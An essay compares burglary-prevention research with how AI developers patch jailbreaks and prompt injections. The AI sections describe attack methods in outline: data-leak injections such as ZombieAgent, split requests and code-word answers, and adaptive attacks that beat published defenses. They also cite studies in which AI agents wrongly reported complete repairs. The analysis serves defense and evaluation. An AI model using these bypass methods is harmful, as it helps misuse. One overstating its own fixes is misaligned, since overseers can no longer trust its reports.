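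The team also did not assign the package at random, so something else happening at the same time could have caused part of the fall. On an estate this size, a single burglar can change the figures. Kirkholt had 29 burglaries in September 1988, many of them committed by one person. A court jailed that person the same month, and in October there were 9 burglaries. If the researchers had assigned the package at random among many estates, such coincidences would have tended to even out. To find out which measures worked, they would also have had to give different estates different combinations of them.

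The published figures allow a rough check on the meters. The table multiplies the yearly totals by the percentages that Forrester and colleagues report for each type of burglary. The results are estimates because the percentages come from incomplete samples of burglaries, which for the first period cover only January to June 1986.

| Type of burglary | Year before the full package | Third year after | Change |
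|---|---|---|---|
| All burglaries | 526 | 132 | −75% |
| Meter cash taken | 252 | 1 | −99% |
| No meter cash taken | 274 | 131 | −52% |
| Audio or video equipment taken | 174 | 57 | −67% |
| Entry through a door | 189 | 71 | −62% |
| Victim had lived there a year or less | 110 | 53 | −52% |
| Home was a maisonette | 58 | 29 | −50% |

Nearly two-thirds of the total fall was in burglaries involving meter cash. Some of these may never have happened, since residents could empty their own meters and report a burglary. Police solved 13 percent of meter cases and 26 percent of others, and the team used this gap to estimate that such false reports made up at most a quarter of all reported burglaries. Removing the meters cannot explain the whole fall, because burglaries without meter theft also fell by half. The table also doesn't prove that removing the meters stopped the meter thefts, since new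 locks may have kept out some of the same burglars.

The evidence is weaker on whether the project reduced repeat burglaries beyond the general decline. The number of households burgled more than once in seven months fell from 41 to 8. But when burglary becomes rarer, repeats fall much faster than first burglaries. If the share of homes burgled drops from one in four to one in ten, the share burgled twice by chance drops from one in 16 to one in 100. The team calculated that the general decline on Kirkholt alone should have cut repeats to 27 percent of their earlier level, or about 11 households. The first report still claimed a further reduction in repeats, but the second acknowledged that there was no statistically persuasive evidence for one.

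Putting victims first may still have been the right choice. The cocoons also protected people who had not been burgled, and the council was improving other homes on the estate under a separate program. Both would reduce first burglaries and so make any special benefit to victims harder to detect.

### What the later schemes achieved

Many towns copied Kirkholt. Grove and colleagues combined 31 evaluations of attempts to prevent repeat victimization, most of them about home burglary. For each scheme they calculated an odds ratio, (*a* × *d*)/(*b* × *c*), where *a* and *b* are the crime counts in the protected area before and after the scheme, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison area. A ratio above 1 means crime fell further, or rose less, in the protected area. For Kirkholt and the rest of its sub-division, the figures for 1986 and 1989 give (512 × 2,160)/(145 × 2,843),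 or about 2.7.

The average scheme did much less. Crime fell by about a sixth relative to the comparison areas across all 31 evaluations, and by up to a fifth in the burglary schemes (an odds ratio of about 1.25). Manning, Wong and Ip (2022) report in *An evaluation of an Australia-based home Burglary prevention program* that, in the same review, repeat victimization fell in 81 percent of the studies, by an average of about 60 percent where researchers could measure it. The two results are compatible. If repeats made up 30 percent of burglaries, cutting them by 60 percent would reduce the total by 18 percent.

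Schemes worked better when they carried out more of what they had planned. According to the College of Policing's *Measures to reduce repeat victimisation* (2023), the review suggests that at least a fifth of the intended targets must receive the measures before any reduction is likely to show up. Some schemes reached only a few of the households they meant to protect. Staff left, agencies stopped communicating, and some residents didn't want the measures.

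Grove and colleagues also found that advice and education often had little effect, because people don't necessarily act on advice. Manning and colleagues give an example from Canberra, where a program called SafeHome sent security experts to burgled homes. Households with incomes below 40,000 Australian dollars could have the recommended changes made at public expense, while 101 better-off clients received only the advice. As far as the researchers knew, only 2 percent of those clients made any changes.

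The Canberra program also reported fewer repeat burglaries, but that result is very weak evidence that it worked. One of 53 surveyed participants (1.9 percent) suffered another burglary, compared with 3.1 percent of burgled homes in the same suburbs. If SafeHome had no effect and participants faced the 3.1 percent risk, the chance of seeing no more than one repeat would still have been about even.

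The main weakness of the older evidence is that areas were not assigned at random in any of the review's 19 burglary studies, as counted by the College of Policing, which were published between 1988 and 2005. The protected and comparison areas sometimes differed in important ways. If organizers chose places where burglary had just peaked or local staff were unusually energetic, the schemes would look better than they were. The College of Policing also notes that the review did not adequately check whether successful schemes were more likely to be published. It still rates the evidence that these schemes reduce crime as very strong, which seems too generous given those problems.

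### Two randomized trials

West Midlands Police ran a trial called Operation Swordfish in Birmingham from September 2012 to March 2013. The evaluators randomly divided the city's 46 policing neighborhoods into two equal groups with similar burglary rates, which avoided the problem of hand-picked areas. In the protected group, officers were supposed to visit each burgled home and its eight nearest neighbors. They explained how local burglars had been getting in and handed out equipment worth about £12 per household. Victims received a light that imitated a television, timers, door and window chimes, and a guard-dog sticker. Neighbors received fewer items.

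Burglars later struck 166 of the 5,140 homes that police recorded as treated, and 260 of the homes in the comparison neighborhoods that would have qualified for treatment. The first count is more than a third lower, but the two groups aren't directly comparable because they were selected differently. A home counted as treated only if police had recorded a visit, while software identified every qualifying home in the comparison group.

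Police had no clear record of a visit for 259 of the 907 burglaries that should have prompted one. The other 648 led to treatment at an average of 7.9 homes each. If the comparison neighborhoods also had 907 burglaries with 7.9 qualifying homes for each, or about 7,200 homes, their rate would be 3.6 percent. The rate for treated homes was 3.2 percent, which would be a reduction of about a tenth. The comparison group may have been a different size, but the example shows how much the raw counts could overstate the effect.

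The evaluators compared how long homes in each group went without another burglary, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). A gap at least that large would appear about 39 percent of the time if the scheme had no effect. In the half of the city with less burglary, neighbors of victims did significantly better (*p* = 0.002). The victims themselves did not benefit significantly in either half.

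The result for neighbors is hard to dismiss as luck, because it would remain significant even after correcting for the roughly seven such comparisons the evaluators made. But the trial assigned whole neighborhoods, and homes in the same neighborhood share local burglars and police. If the analysis treated those homes as independent, it overstated the evidence. It is also not obvious why neighbors would have benefited when victims, who received more equipment, did not. The trial included about seven times as many neighbors as victims, so it had a much better chance of detecting a small effect among neighbors.

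*Interrupting 'Near Repeat' Burglary Patterns* (Amendola, Groff and Taniguchi, 2018) describes the American trial, which tested warnings to residents near a recent burglary. Police in Baltimore County, Maryland, and Redlands, California, used software that drew a high-risk zone around each newly burgled home and randomly assigned the zone to one of two groups. In 190 zones, uniformed volunteers told residents about the burglary, gave them prevention tips and offered a security audit. If nobody was home, they left the information on the door. Residents of the other 185 zones received ordinary policing.

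The trial found no significant reduction over four, eight or twelve weeks. There was a hint of one at two weeks, when there had been 10 further burglaries in the unwarned zones and two in the warned ones. By a rough calculation that treats each burglary as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. But the researchers examined five overlapping periods, and neither site's result was significant by itself, so it would take another trial to confirm the reduction.

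### Why the randomized results were weaker

The randomized schemes were much weaker than the Kirkholt package. Kirkholt spent £75,000 on security hardware alone, or about £144 per burglary over the three years, in 1980s money. The project also removed the cash that many burglars were after. Swordfish gave each home £12 worth of equipment, most of which worked only if residents set it up and kept using it, and the American volunteers handed out only information. A weak effect was predictable because advice had produced disappointing results in earlier studies.

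Police had no clear record of treating anyone after 29 percent of the Swordfish burglaries. Missed visits would dilute any effect on a whole neighborhood, but they do less to explain the *p* = 0.39 result, because it excludes homes without a recorded visit. Adding those homes back made no substantial difference.

A bigger problem may be that many residents of the comparison neighborhoods also received prevention advice. In a survey with a 12 percent response rate, about 60 percent of respondents there said police had contacted them with such advice in the past year, compared with 80 percent in the treated neighborhoods. If that contact reduced the risk of burglary by a fifth, the average risk would fall to 84 percent of its original level in the treated neighborhoods and 88 percent in the others. A trial this size could easily miss that difference, which is less than 5 percent. The difference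 would be larger if the equipment also worked.

The small number of burglaries seriously limited the American trial. The 185 unwarned zones had only 10 further burglaries in two weeks, or about 5 for every 100 zones. The researchers would have needed about 870 zones in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a scheme that halved this rate. Amendola and colleagues also mention delays, because residents often discovered burglaries late, analysts in Baltimore County did not work weekends, and volunteers there could treat only one zone a day.

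The low numbers also limit what even a perfect scheme could achieve. If only about 5 in 100 zones have another burglary within two weeks, protecting all 100 perfectly for that time would prevent about five burglaries. A police department with years of records can find statistically significant clustering of burglaries in space and time even when the number of preventable crimes is small.

The number of preventable repeats also varies from place to place. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Prevention of repeat burglary* reports that about 23 percent of burgled households are burgled more than once in a year. In the Canberra suburbs it was 3.1 percent, though the two figures may come from different counting methods. Halving the risk would spare between 11 and 12 of every 100 victims a second burglary at the New Zealand rate, but fewer than two at the Canberra rate.

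The early studies probably also overestimated the effect. Kirkholt had unusually high burglary rates and an unusually easy source of cash, and the later schemes that Grove and colleagues reviewed achieved far less on average. Overall, the evidence suggests that cheap equipment and advice have a small effect at best. Neither randomized trial tested anything close to the Kirkholt measures, so the evidence doesn't show that strong protection fails.

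### Where the burglars went

Even a real fall in burglary would be worth less if the burglars had moved elsewhere. Kirkholt had 195 fewer burglaries in 1987 than in 1986, while the rest of the sub-division had 37 more. These figures don't rule out complete displacement, because burglary in the surrounding area might otherwise have fallen. If it would have fallen by about 6 percent, all 195 burglaries could have moved there. Burglary in that area did fall by 19 percent over the two years to 1988, so such a decline is plausible.

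Other evidence makes large-scale displacement less likely. Most of the burglars interviewed had walked to the house they burgled, usually less than a mile, so displaced crime would probably have appeared nearby. But monthly burglary figures for nearby areas did not rise as Kirkholt's fell. Other crime for profit, excluding a trivial amount of fraud, rose by 9 percent on the estate in the first year, compared with 24 percent in the rest of the sub-division. Criminal damage rose faster on Kirkholt, which the researchers attributed to residents reporting more of it and perhaps to failed break-ins.

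Swordfish found no sign of displacement within the treated neighborhoods either. As police treated more homes, burglary in those neighborhoods fell slightly relative to the others, although the effect was just short of statistical significance in one of the models. If burglars had moved to the next unprotected house, the neighborhood total should not have fallen. In the American trial, areas just outside the warned zones had significantly fewer burglaries over eight weeks than areas just outside the unwarned zones. That could mean the benefit spread, but the warned zones themselves showed no significant benefit, so the result is hard to interpret.

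Changes among the remaining burglaries can look like displacement when they are not. On Kirkholt, burglaries through a door and burglaries of maisonettes each fell by at least half, as the table shows. Other burglaries fell even more, so the proportion of burglars who came in through a door rose from 36 to 54 percent, and maisonettes' share of burglaries doubled. Someone who saw only those percentages might conclude that burglars had switched to doors and maisonettes.

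The average loss per burglary also doubled, from £190 to £396, before allowing for inflation. Forrester and colleagues suspected that the package had deterred opportunists and left the more committed burglars. Similarly, the attacks that remain after a patch may look more skilled only because the patch stopped the easy ones, so a developer reading the attack logs needs the number of each type of attack as well as its share.

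Protecting victims would have some value even if every burglary it prevented happened at another home instead. Forrester and colleagues argue that spreading burglaries across more households is fairer than letting the same few suffer repeatedly. This argument applies only partly to AI, because an attacker blocked by one product may move to another where a successful attack does more harm.

### What a developer can carry over

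None of these schemes involved software, so applying their results to AI models is an inference. The best-supported lesson is that a company with too few staff to investigate hundreds of safeguarded behaviors at once should start with those that failed recently. Products that share a component with the one that failed are the equivalent of neighbors and should also be checked early. Before assigning staff to this, the company should use its logs to estimate how many repeats even a perfect response would prevent.

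The Kirkholt team also did its interviews before it installed better locks. If it had ordered the locks first, it would have put some of them in frames that gave way when pushed. A filter for suspicious wording has the same weakness if the agent behind it can still send private data to a stranger. Removing the coin meters took away what many burglars came for, and developers can sometimes take away what attackers want by limiting what an agent can access.

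The trials also give reason for caution about easy fixes that depend on other people. The Canberra figures suggest that few business customers would act on a notice advising them to tighten their own instructions. An optional setting such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode protects only those who turn it on. Incomplete coverage is probably more dangerous for AI products than for houses, because a burglar has to find an unprotected home on foot, while an attacker with a script can try all of a company's products in minutes and use whichever one was not patched.

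## Choosing the repair and applying it in time

Suppose a company learns that a stranger's email can make its AI assistant leak private data. It could block the wording of that email the same afternoon, but the block will probably fail against the next malicious email. It could instead spend months redesigning the assistant so that no email can have this effect, but users would remain exposed until the redesign was ready. Most developers also have several options in between.

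### Six repairs, from the narrowest to the deepest

| Repair | How it works | How fast | Cost to ordinary users | Returns it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the observed attack | A rule rejects text or actions that match the reported ones | Hours or days | Usually small | Exact copies and close edits |
| Retrain a filter | A separate program learns from the attack and from variants that another model generates | Days or weeks | It blocks some harmless requests | Variants that resemble the training examples |
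| Retrain the model | Further training teaches the model to refuse or ignore the attack | Weeks or months | More refusals, and perhaps weaker performance elsewhere | Variants of the same technique, in every product that adopts the new weights |
| Restrict the product | The company turns off a feature, limits access or requires approval | Hours, if the control already exists | Everyone affected loses the feature | Any attack that needs the feature |
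| Separate instructions from data | A new design stops strangers' text from choosing the agent's actions | Months | Some open-ended tasks stop working | Most injections, however worded |
| Remove the reward | The company takes private data or dangerous knowledge out of reach | Minutes for a data connection; a new training run for knowledge | The legitimate uses of that data or knowledge disappear too | Any attack on that system that seeks that reward |

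The table orders the six repairs by how much of the attack's path each removes. The order is a judgment and the speeds are rough estimates, because nobody appears to have compared all six on the same failure. The rule that ZombieAgent got around belongs in the top row because it blocked only one step of the attack.

Deeper repairs can be quick. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order, and a company can disconnect an agent from a mailbox in minutes. Removing Kirkholt's coin meters was a similar repair. Repairs are slow when the developer tries to keep the product as useful as before.

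### How well fast repairs work

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could defend a model after seeing one example of each attack. They chose six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request or leading up to it over several messages. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, applying the same strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers then used these imitations to adapt five defenses.

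A retrained filter worked best. On average, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same type by 99.6 percent and that of unseen altered versions by 93.6 percent, so the altered versions kept 16 times as much of their original success (6.4 percent compared with 0.4 percent). Lists of forbidden text patterns, which are close to the narrowest repair in the table, also worked well against attacks of the original type, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the filter did.

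Without the imitations, 12 percent of attacks still got past the retrained filter across both sets of tests, compared with about 1.3 percent with all 1,000 imitations per strategy. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, perhaps partly because the researchers trained and tested the filter on harmless requests from the same collection.

These results are from 2024 and the models tested are now old. The researchers also chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep changing an attack until it worked. And the method assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, because until someone does, there is no example to learn from.

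Piet and colleagues, whose fixed filter declined over nine months of 2023 data, also tested regular updates. When allowed to block only 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the filter missed 4 percent of jailbreaks without updates and 0.3 percent with weekly retraining. The retraining needed no new human labels, because the filter trained on its own labels for each week's prompts. Human labels for every prompt would have done no better. Even at that false-alarm rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them.

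Self-labeling worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's filter could detect most of the next week's attacks. But about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 distinct exploits, which the researchers sampled according to users' votes and combined with different harmful requests. Many exploits therefore reappeared, which probably made weekly updates look more effective than they would be on a live service.

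The study did not test attackers who adapt to the filter. Such attackers could look for prompts that it wrongly labels harmless, and the next round of training would reinforce the mistake. For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues suggest their other detector, which tries a suspected exploit on other harmful questions. It missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless requests, so it is better suited to alerting human analysts than to blocking users.

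### Filters that start from the harm

A filter trained only on past attacks tends to miss new kinds. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start instead from written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model writes requests and answers that illustrate the rules, then rewords, translates and disguises them (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The developer trains two filters on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

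In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic. They increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a separate test, 405 people were invited to attack an earlier prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had gotten it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

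However, the human test and the overhead figures come from different versions of the filters. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attack refused far more harmless requests than the later version. Anthropic has since acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty on the filters found one universal jailbreak.

The next version repaired a more basic weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack on the original design. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got the model to answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. The original design used separate filters for prompts and answers, so neither filter could check the two together. Teaching the filters to recognize particular code words would have left that gap in place, so the researchers built a filter that reads the answer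 along with the conversation.

This filter increased the computing required by half, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. The check reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, and sends only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the filter. The final system needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the old design. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 percent reported for the first system, but the old-style system they built for their own tests is a closer comparison. That system refused 0.073 percent, which means refusals fell by about a third.

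The evidence that the new system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. At the old rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. Even then, they would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding no more than one, if attempts were independent and the testers equally skilled.

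Experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an automated attack that got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology requests past the filters on three Claude models, with little loss in answer quality. Such filters seem to stop most attackers, but not those with money and patience.

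### Restricting the product first

Anthropic began with a biology repair that was broader than the danger and narrowed it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch, the company blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. In August, after several weeks of rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice, the company reduced these diversions by about 85 percent.

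The restrictions also limited legitimate users. In June, someone asking about a lab result could get an answer from the weaker model, and even after the August update, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that independent testers could not fully assess Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one test, ProgramBench, the diversion rate was 100 percent.

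This order makes sense when one successful attack could be disastrous. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate in that case, because the developer learns from the failure only after it has done the damage. Rapid response works better where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers to do anything serious.

### Separating instructions from data

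CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, is meant to prevent injected text from controlling an agent's actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how it splits the work between two models. A planner decides which steps to take without seeing emails, web pages or other tool results. A second model reads that material but makes no decisions.

For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox. The planner writes a program that finds the bill, has the second model extract the amount, and pays the usual supplier. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the second model may be fooled, but it cannot add a step to the program.

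Another layer of ordinary software checks each action before it happens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these checks are based on where a piece of data came from and where it is about to go. For instance, a rule could let the amount on a bill reach the payment tool but stop a medical record from reaching a stranger's address. Because the checks are outside the model, a developer can use them without access to its weights. They also don't depend on recognizing any particular attack.

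The design does not protect the agent from false information in strangers' text. An email with a false amount could still cause the wrong payment, even though the agent followed the right plan. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes these attacks on an agent's data from attacks on its choice of task. The design is also hard to use for requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

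Another limit is that the planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that some of Python's features make it hard to analyze a program in advance and guarantee where information will flow. Without that guarantee, data could still leak through an agent's choices, as it did in ZombieAgent.

Nor does the design help against ordinary jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and there is no untrusted text to separate.

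### Changing what the model knows

For jailbreaks, the deeper options are to retrain the model or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Retraining can protect every product that uses the new weights, but it has a mixed record. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke one of the strongest training methods within hours of its release. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can also train away its refusals.

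*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead tested filtering dangerous material out of the text a model initially learns from. Even if a jailbreak gets such a model to stop refusing, it can't retrieve knowledge the model never acquired. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), which made them more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after initial training.

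An attacker could still supply the missing knowledge by pasting a dangerous document into the prompt or using an agent that can search the web. *Deep Ignorance* also leaves open whether 10,000 steps is enough, since that depends on the resources of people the developer doesn't control. Combining the filtering with later safeguards brought some additional benefit.

Filtering also removes knowledge that other people need. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that removed everything about toxins might leave a model unable to help develop the next such drug. Because filtering requires training a new model from the beginning, it can't stop a jailbreak that people are using this week. It is more useful for the next model, if the company records what knowledge attackers have been seeking.

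### How much a late repair misses

Suppose a first attack raises the risk of more attacks, and this extra risk halves every two weeks. Half of the total extra risk falls in the first two weeks and another quarter in the next two, so a repair that arrives after four weeks comes too late to prevent three-quarters of it. In general, a repair that takes *T* weeks comes too late to prevent a share of 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*), where *h* is the extra risk's half-life in weeks.

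Nobody appears to have measured *h* for jailbreaks, and it probably varies widely. Most of the reuse in Tensor Trust came within a day. If the extra risk halves every day, 99 percent of it has passed by the time a week-long repair is finished. But some persona prompts circulated for more than 240 days, and if the risk halves only every six months, just 10 percent of it has passed after a four-week repair. The extra risk begins when attackers learn of the attack. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, but Radware kept the flaw secret until after the fix, so the delay may have done little harm.

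The calculation covers only the boost. A lasting weakness keeps producing failures at the same rate, so a deep repair is worth making even after the extra attacks fade. In a hypothetical product, the weakness leads to one successful attack a week. News of the first attack initially adds four more a week, and that number halves every two weeks. A quick patch arrives after half a week and stops 80 percent of the extra attacks but none of the others. A redesign stops both kinds.

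| Response | Successful attacks in 26 weeks |
|---|---|
| No repair | 38 |
| Quick patch only | 30 |
| Redesign after 8 weeks, without a quick patch | 19 |
| Quick patch, then redesign after 8 weeks | 12 |
| Quick patch, then redesign after 16 weeks | 20 |

The best result comes from applying the quick patch and the redesign, without letting the patch delay the redesign. If the patch delays the redesign from week 8 to week 16, the product ends up slightly worse off than if the company had skipped the patch. In this example, the patch breaks even at a delay of about seven weeks. If the lasting weakness led to three attacks a week instead of one, the break-even delay would be a little over two weeks.

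A quick patch can delay the redesign if the same engineers have to write and maintain the patch. It can also make the problem look solved, because reports fall sharply in the first month, even though some of that fall would have happened without the patch. A manager who sees the fall may give the redesign a lower priority. The company could give the redesign its own staff and deadline before releasing the patch.

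Quick patches are most useful when an attack is already public and the deeper repair will take months. They are harder to justify when nobody outside the company knows of the attack and the deeper repair is nearly ready, since attackers may learn where to look from the patch. If one more successful attack would be intolerable, the company should restrict or suspend the feature while it works on the repair.

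### Sibling models and shared components

The choice of repair partly determines how quickly a company can protect sibling models and any products that share a component with the one that failed. The company can put a filter that reads only text in front of another model the same day, although it should check how often the filter blocks harmless requests there. The low-compute check in Anthropic's newer system uses one model's internal calculations, so Anthropic would probably have to train another version for each sibling.

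The model that receives diverted requests is also a neighbor. When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocked a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sent it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If the same attack had worked on Opus 4.8, the diversion would have limited the attacker to a less capable model without stopping the attack. Developers should therefore also test every reported attack on the fallback model.

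0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a jailbreak score that takes neighbors into account. The score runs from 0 to 10 and is used in a bounty program for AI flaws. Up to 2.5 points depend on the share of tested companies whose models the attack affects, and up to 1.5 on the share of tested models. A technique that works on every tested model therefore gets four points, however dangerous its results are. That seems sensible for deciding whom to warn, but less so for deciding how urgently one company should act, because an attack on a single powerful model can be extremely serious.

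### Warning other developers

Companies can share such warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws (including jailbreaks), threats and worrying capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the agreement has led members to exchange security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks, under rules that protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

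The Forum doesn't report how many flaws its members have shared or how long warnings take to arrive. In the timing example above, a warning that takes a month may be nearly useless. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also calls for clearer legal protections for companies that share information, which suggests that some still hesitate to do so. xAI and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models are not members.

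Outside researchers can warn several companies at once, but many companies make this difficult. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. It describes Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 as unusually open, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same technique to other affected companies. But the program pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks in other areas, such as biological weapons.

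Governments have begun to ask for faster warnings. The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems essential and commits its signers to information sharing and early warning. It is more cautious about the details. The signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and other signs of serious harm, and agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

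A returning jailbreak might count as a sign of serious harm, but the declaration doesn't say so or set a deadline for reporting one. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and notes that others could still join, which may account for some of the difference. Neither list includes Google, Meta or xAI.

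### Attackers who move to a weaker model

Even if every company repaired its own failures promptly, attackers could move to whichever model was easiest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for four leading models of July 2026. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only $24 for the cheapest subject on Grok. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

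The costs depend on the attack method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying paper, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one dangerous subject. For the two weaker models, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches. A better method might also have broken the other two models, so the $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried.

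These figures show that attackers have a strong reason to move to weaker models, but not that they have done so. To find out, researchers would need to check whether attacks on weaker models rise after a developer patches a stronger one. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could do this by comparing their logs, but xAI's would be missing.

Displacement also does less harm if the weaker safeguards protect a less capable model. An attacker who wants help with an advanced cyberattack gains little from an easily broken model that can't provide it. But almost any model can write a phishing email, so patching one may prevent very little. This is a good argument for FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, which consists entirely of defenses that other developers already use. Raising the least protected models to that standard would probably reduce such misuse more than further improving the best protected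 ones.

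## Testing a patch before calling the failure fixed

Repeating the attack that prompted a patch shows only whether the patch stops that attack. OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak would have passed this test because it blocked a step that ShadowLeak needed, but ZombieAgent worked without that step.

### When someone attacks the patch itself

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a software patch stops the attack that prompted it but fails against a new one. For each of 101 known flaws in open-source programs, one AI agent wrote a working attack, and a second agent changed the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the same flaw in the changed program, and found one in 41 of the 101 runs.

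Further patches did no better. The second agent repaired those 41 programs again, and new attacks succeeded against 15 of them. After a third patch, new attacks succeeded against 8 of those 15, and after a fourth, against 4 of those 8. The experiment stopped there. With other AI models in both roles, the share of runs with at least one bypass ranged from 31 to 47 percent. The system rejected exact repeats of earlier attacks, but nobody checked whether each new attack worked differently, so 41 percent is an upper limit on the rate of distinct bypasses.

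AI agents wrote these patches, but human developers leave similar gaps. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found at least one attack that still worked after the project's official fix. One such fix, from 2016, was meant to stop a Java library from writing files outside a chosen folder. It compared only the beginnings of the folder names, so a neighboring folder whose name started with the same letters also passed. The project corrected the check more than nine years later.

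That share is far higher than in the study by Qi and colleagues, where the first fix was incomplete for 2.6 percent of open-source flaws. The main reason is probably that Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for gaps, while the lower figure includes only gaps that someone found and recorded. The 101 flaws were also not a random sample.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing software, mostly with flaws that were not public. After the defender changed the code, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. The attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke something the software had to do, so a win did not necessarily mean that the attacker had got around a working patch. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but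 the attacker then read the patch and got around it.

In the same study, at least one other attack succeeded in 92 of the 524 test intervals (about 18 percent) in which the original attack had stopped working. However, some of the tests ran when repairs were only half finished, and many came from the same sessions.

The agents also judged their own work poorly. In 9 of the 12 cases where an agent reported a complete repair of a nonpublic flaw, outside tests gave the repair less than full marks. Iranmanesh and colleagues avoided this problem by having a separate program run every attack and record it as successful, blocked or inconclusive. They never counted an inconclusive run as blocked, because a broken test can look like a successful patch. A developer testing a model should likewise record timeouts and empty replies as inconclusive, not as refusals.

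The percentages don't carry over to AI models. A software attack that fails once will usually fail again if nothing changes, whereas a model may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it on the tenth. A programmer can also state exactly which folder a program may write to, but nobody has defined harmful requests that precisely. Still, with models as with software, a developer who uses an attack to build a patch can't also use it as an independent test. Models are probably harder to repair completely than ordinary software, so there is little reason to expect fewer bypasses.

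### Defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Developers had usually tested such defenses on fixed sets of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defense.

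For each defense, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. In some attacks, a language model learned by trial and error to write better prompts. In others, a program kept the most promising prompts and varied them, or used the target model's internal calculations to guide its search. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
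|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 tested) | Extra text marks or repeats the user's real task, or steers the model away from harmful answers | More than 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks (3 tested) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters (4 tested) | Another program flags suspicious text | 71% against one, more than 90% against the others |
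| Hidden checks (2 tested) | The system runs a secret task to see whether outside text has changed the model's behavior | 76% against one, or 95% if attackers knew its design; the other failed in every case |

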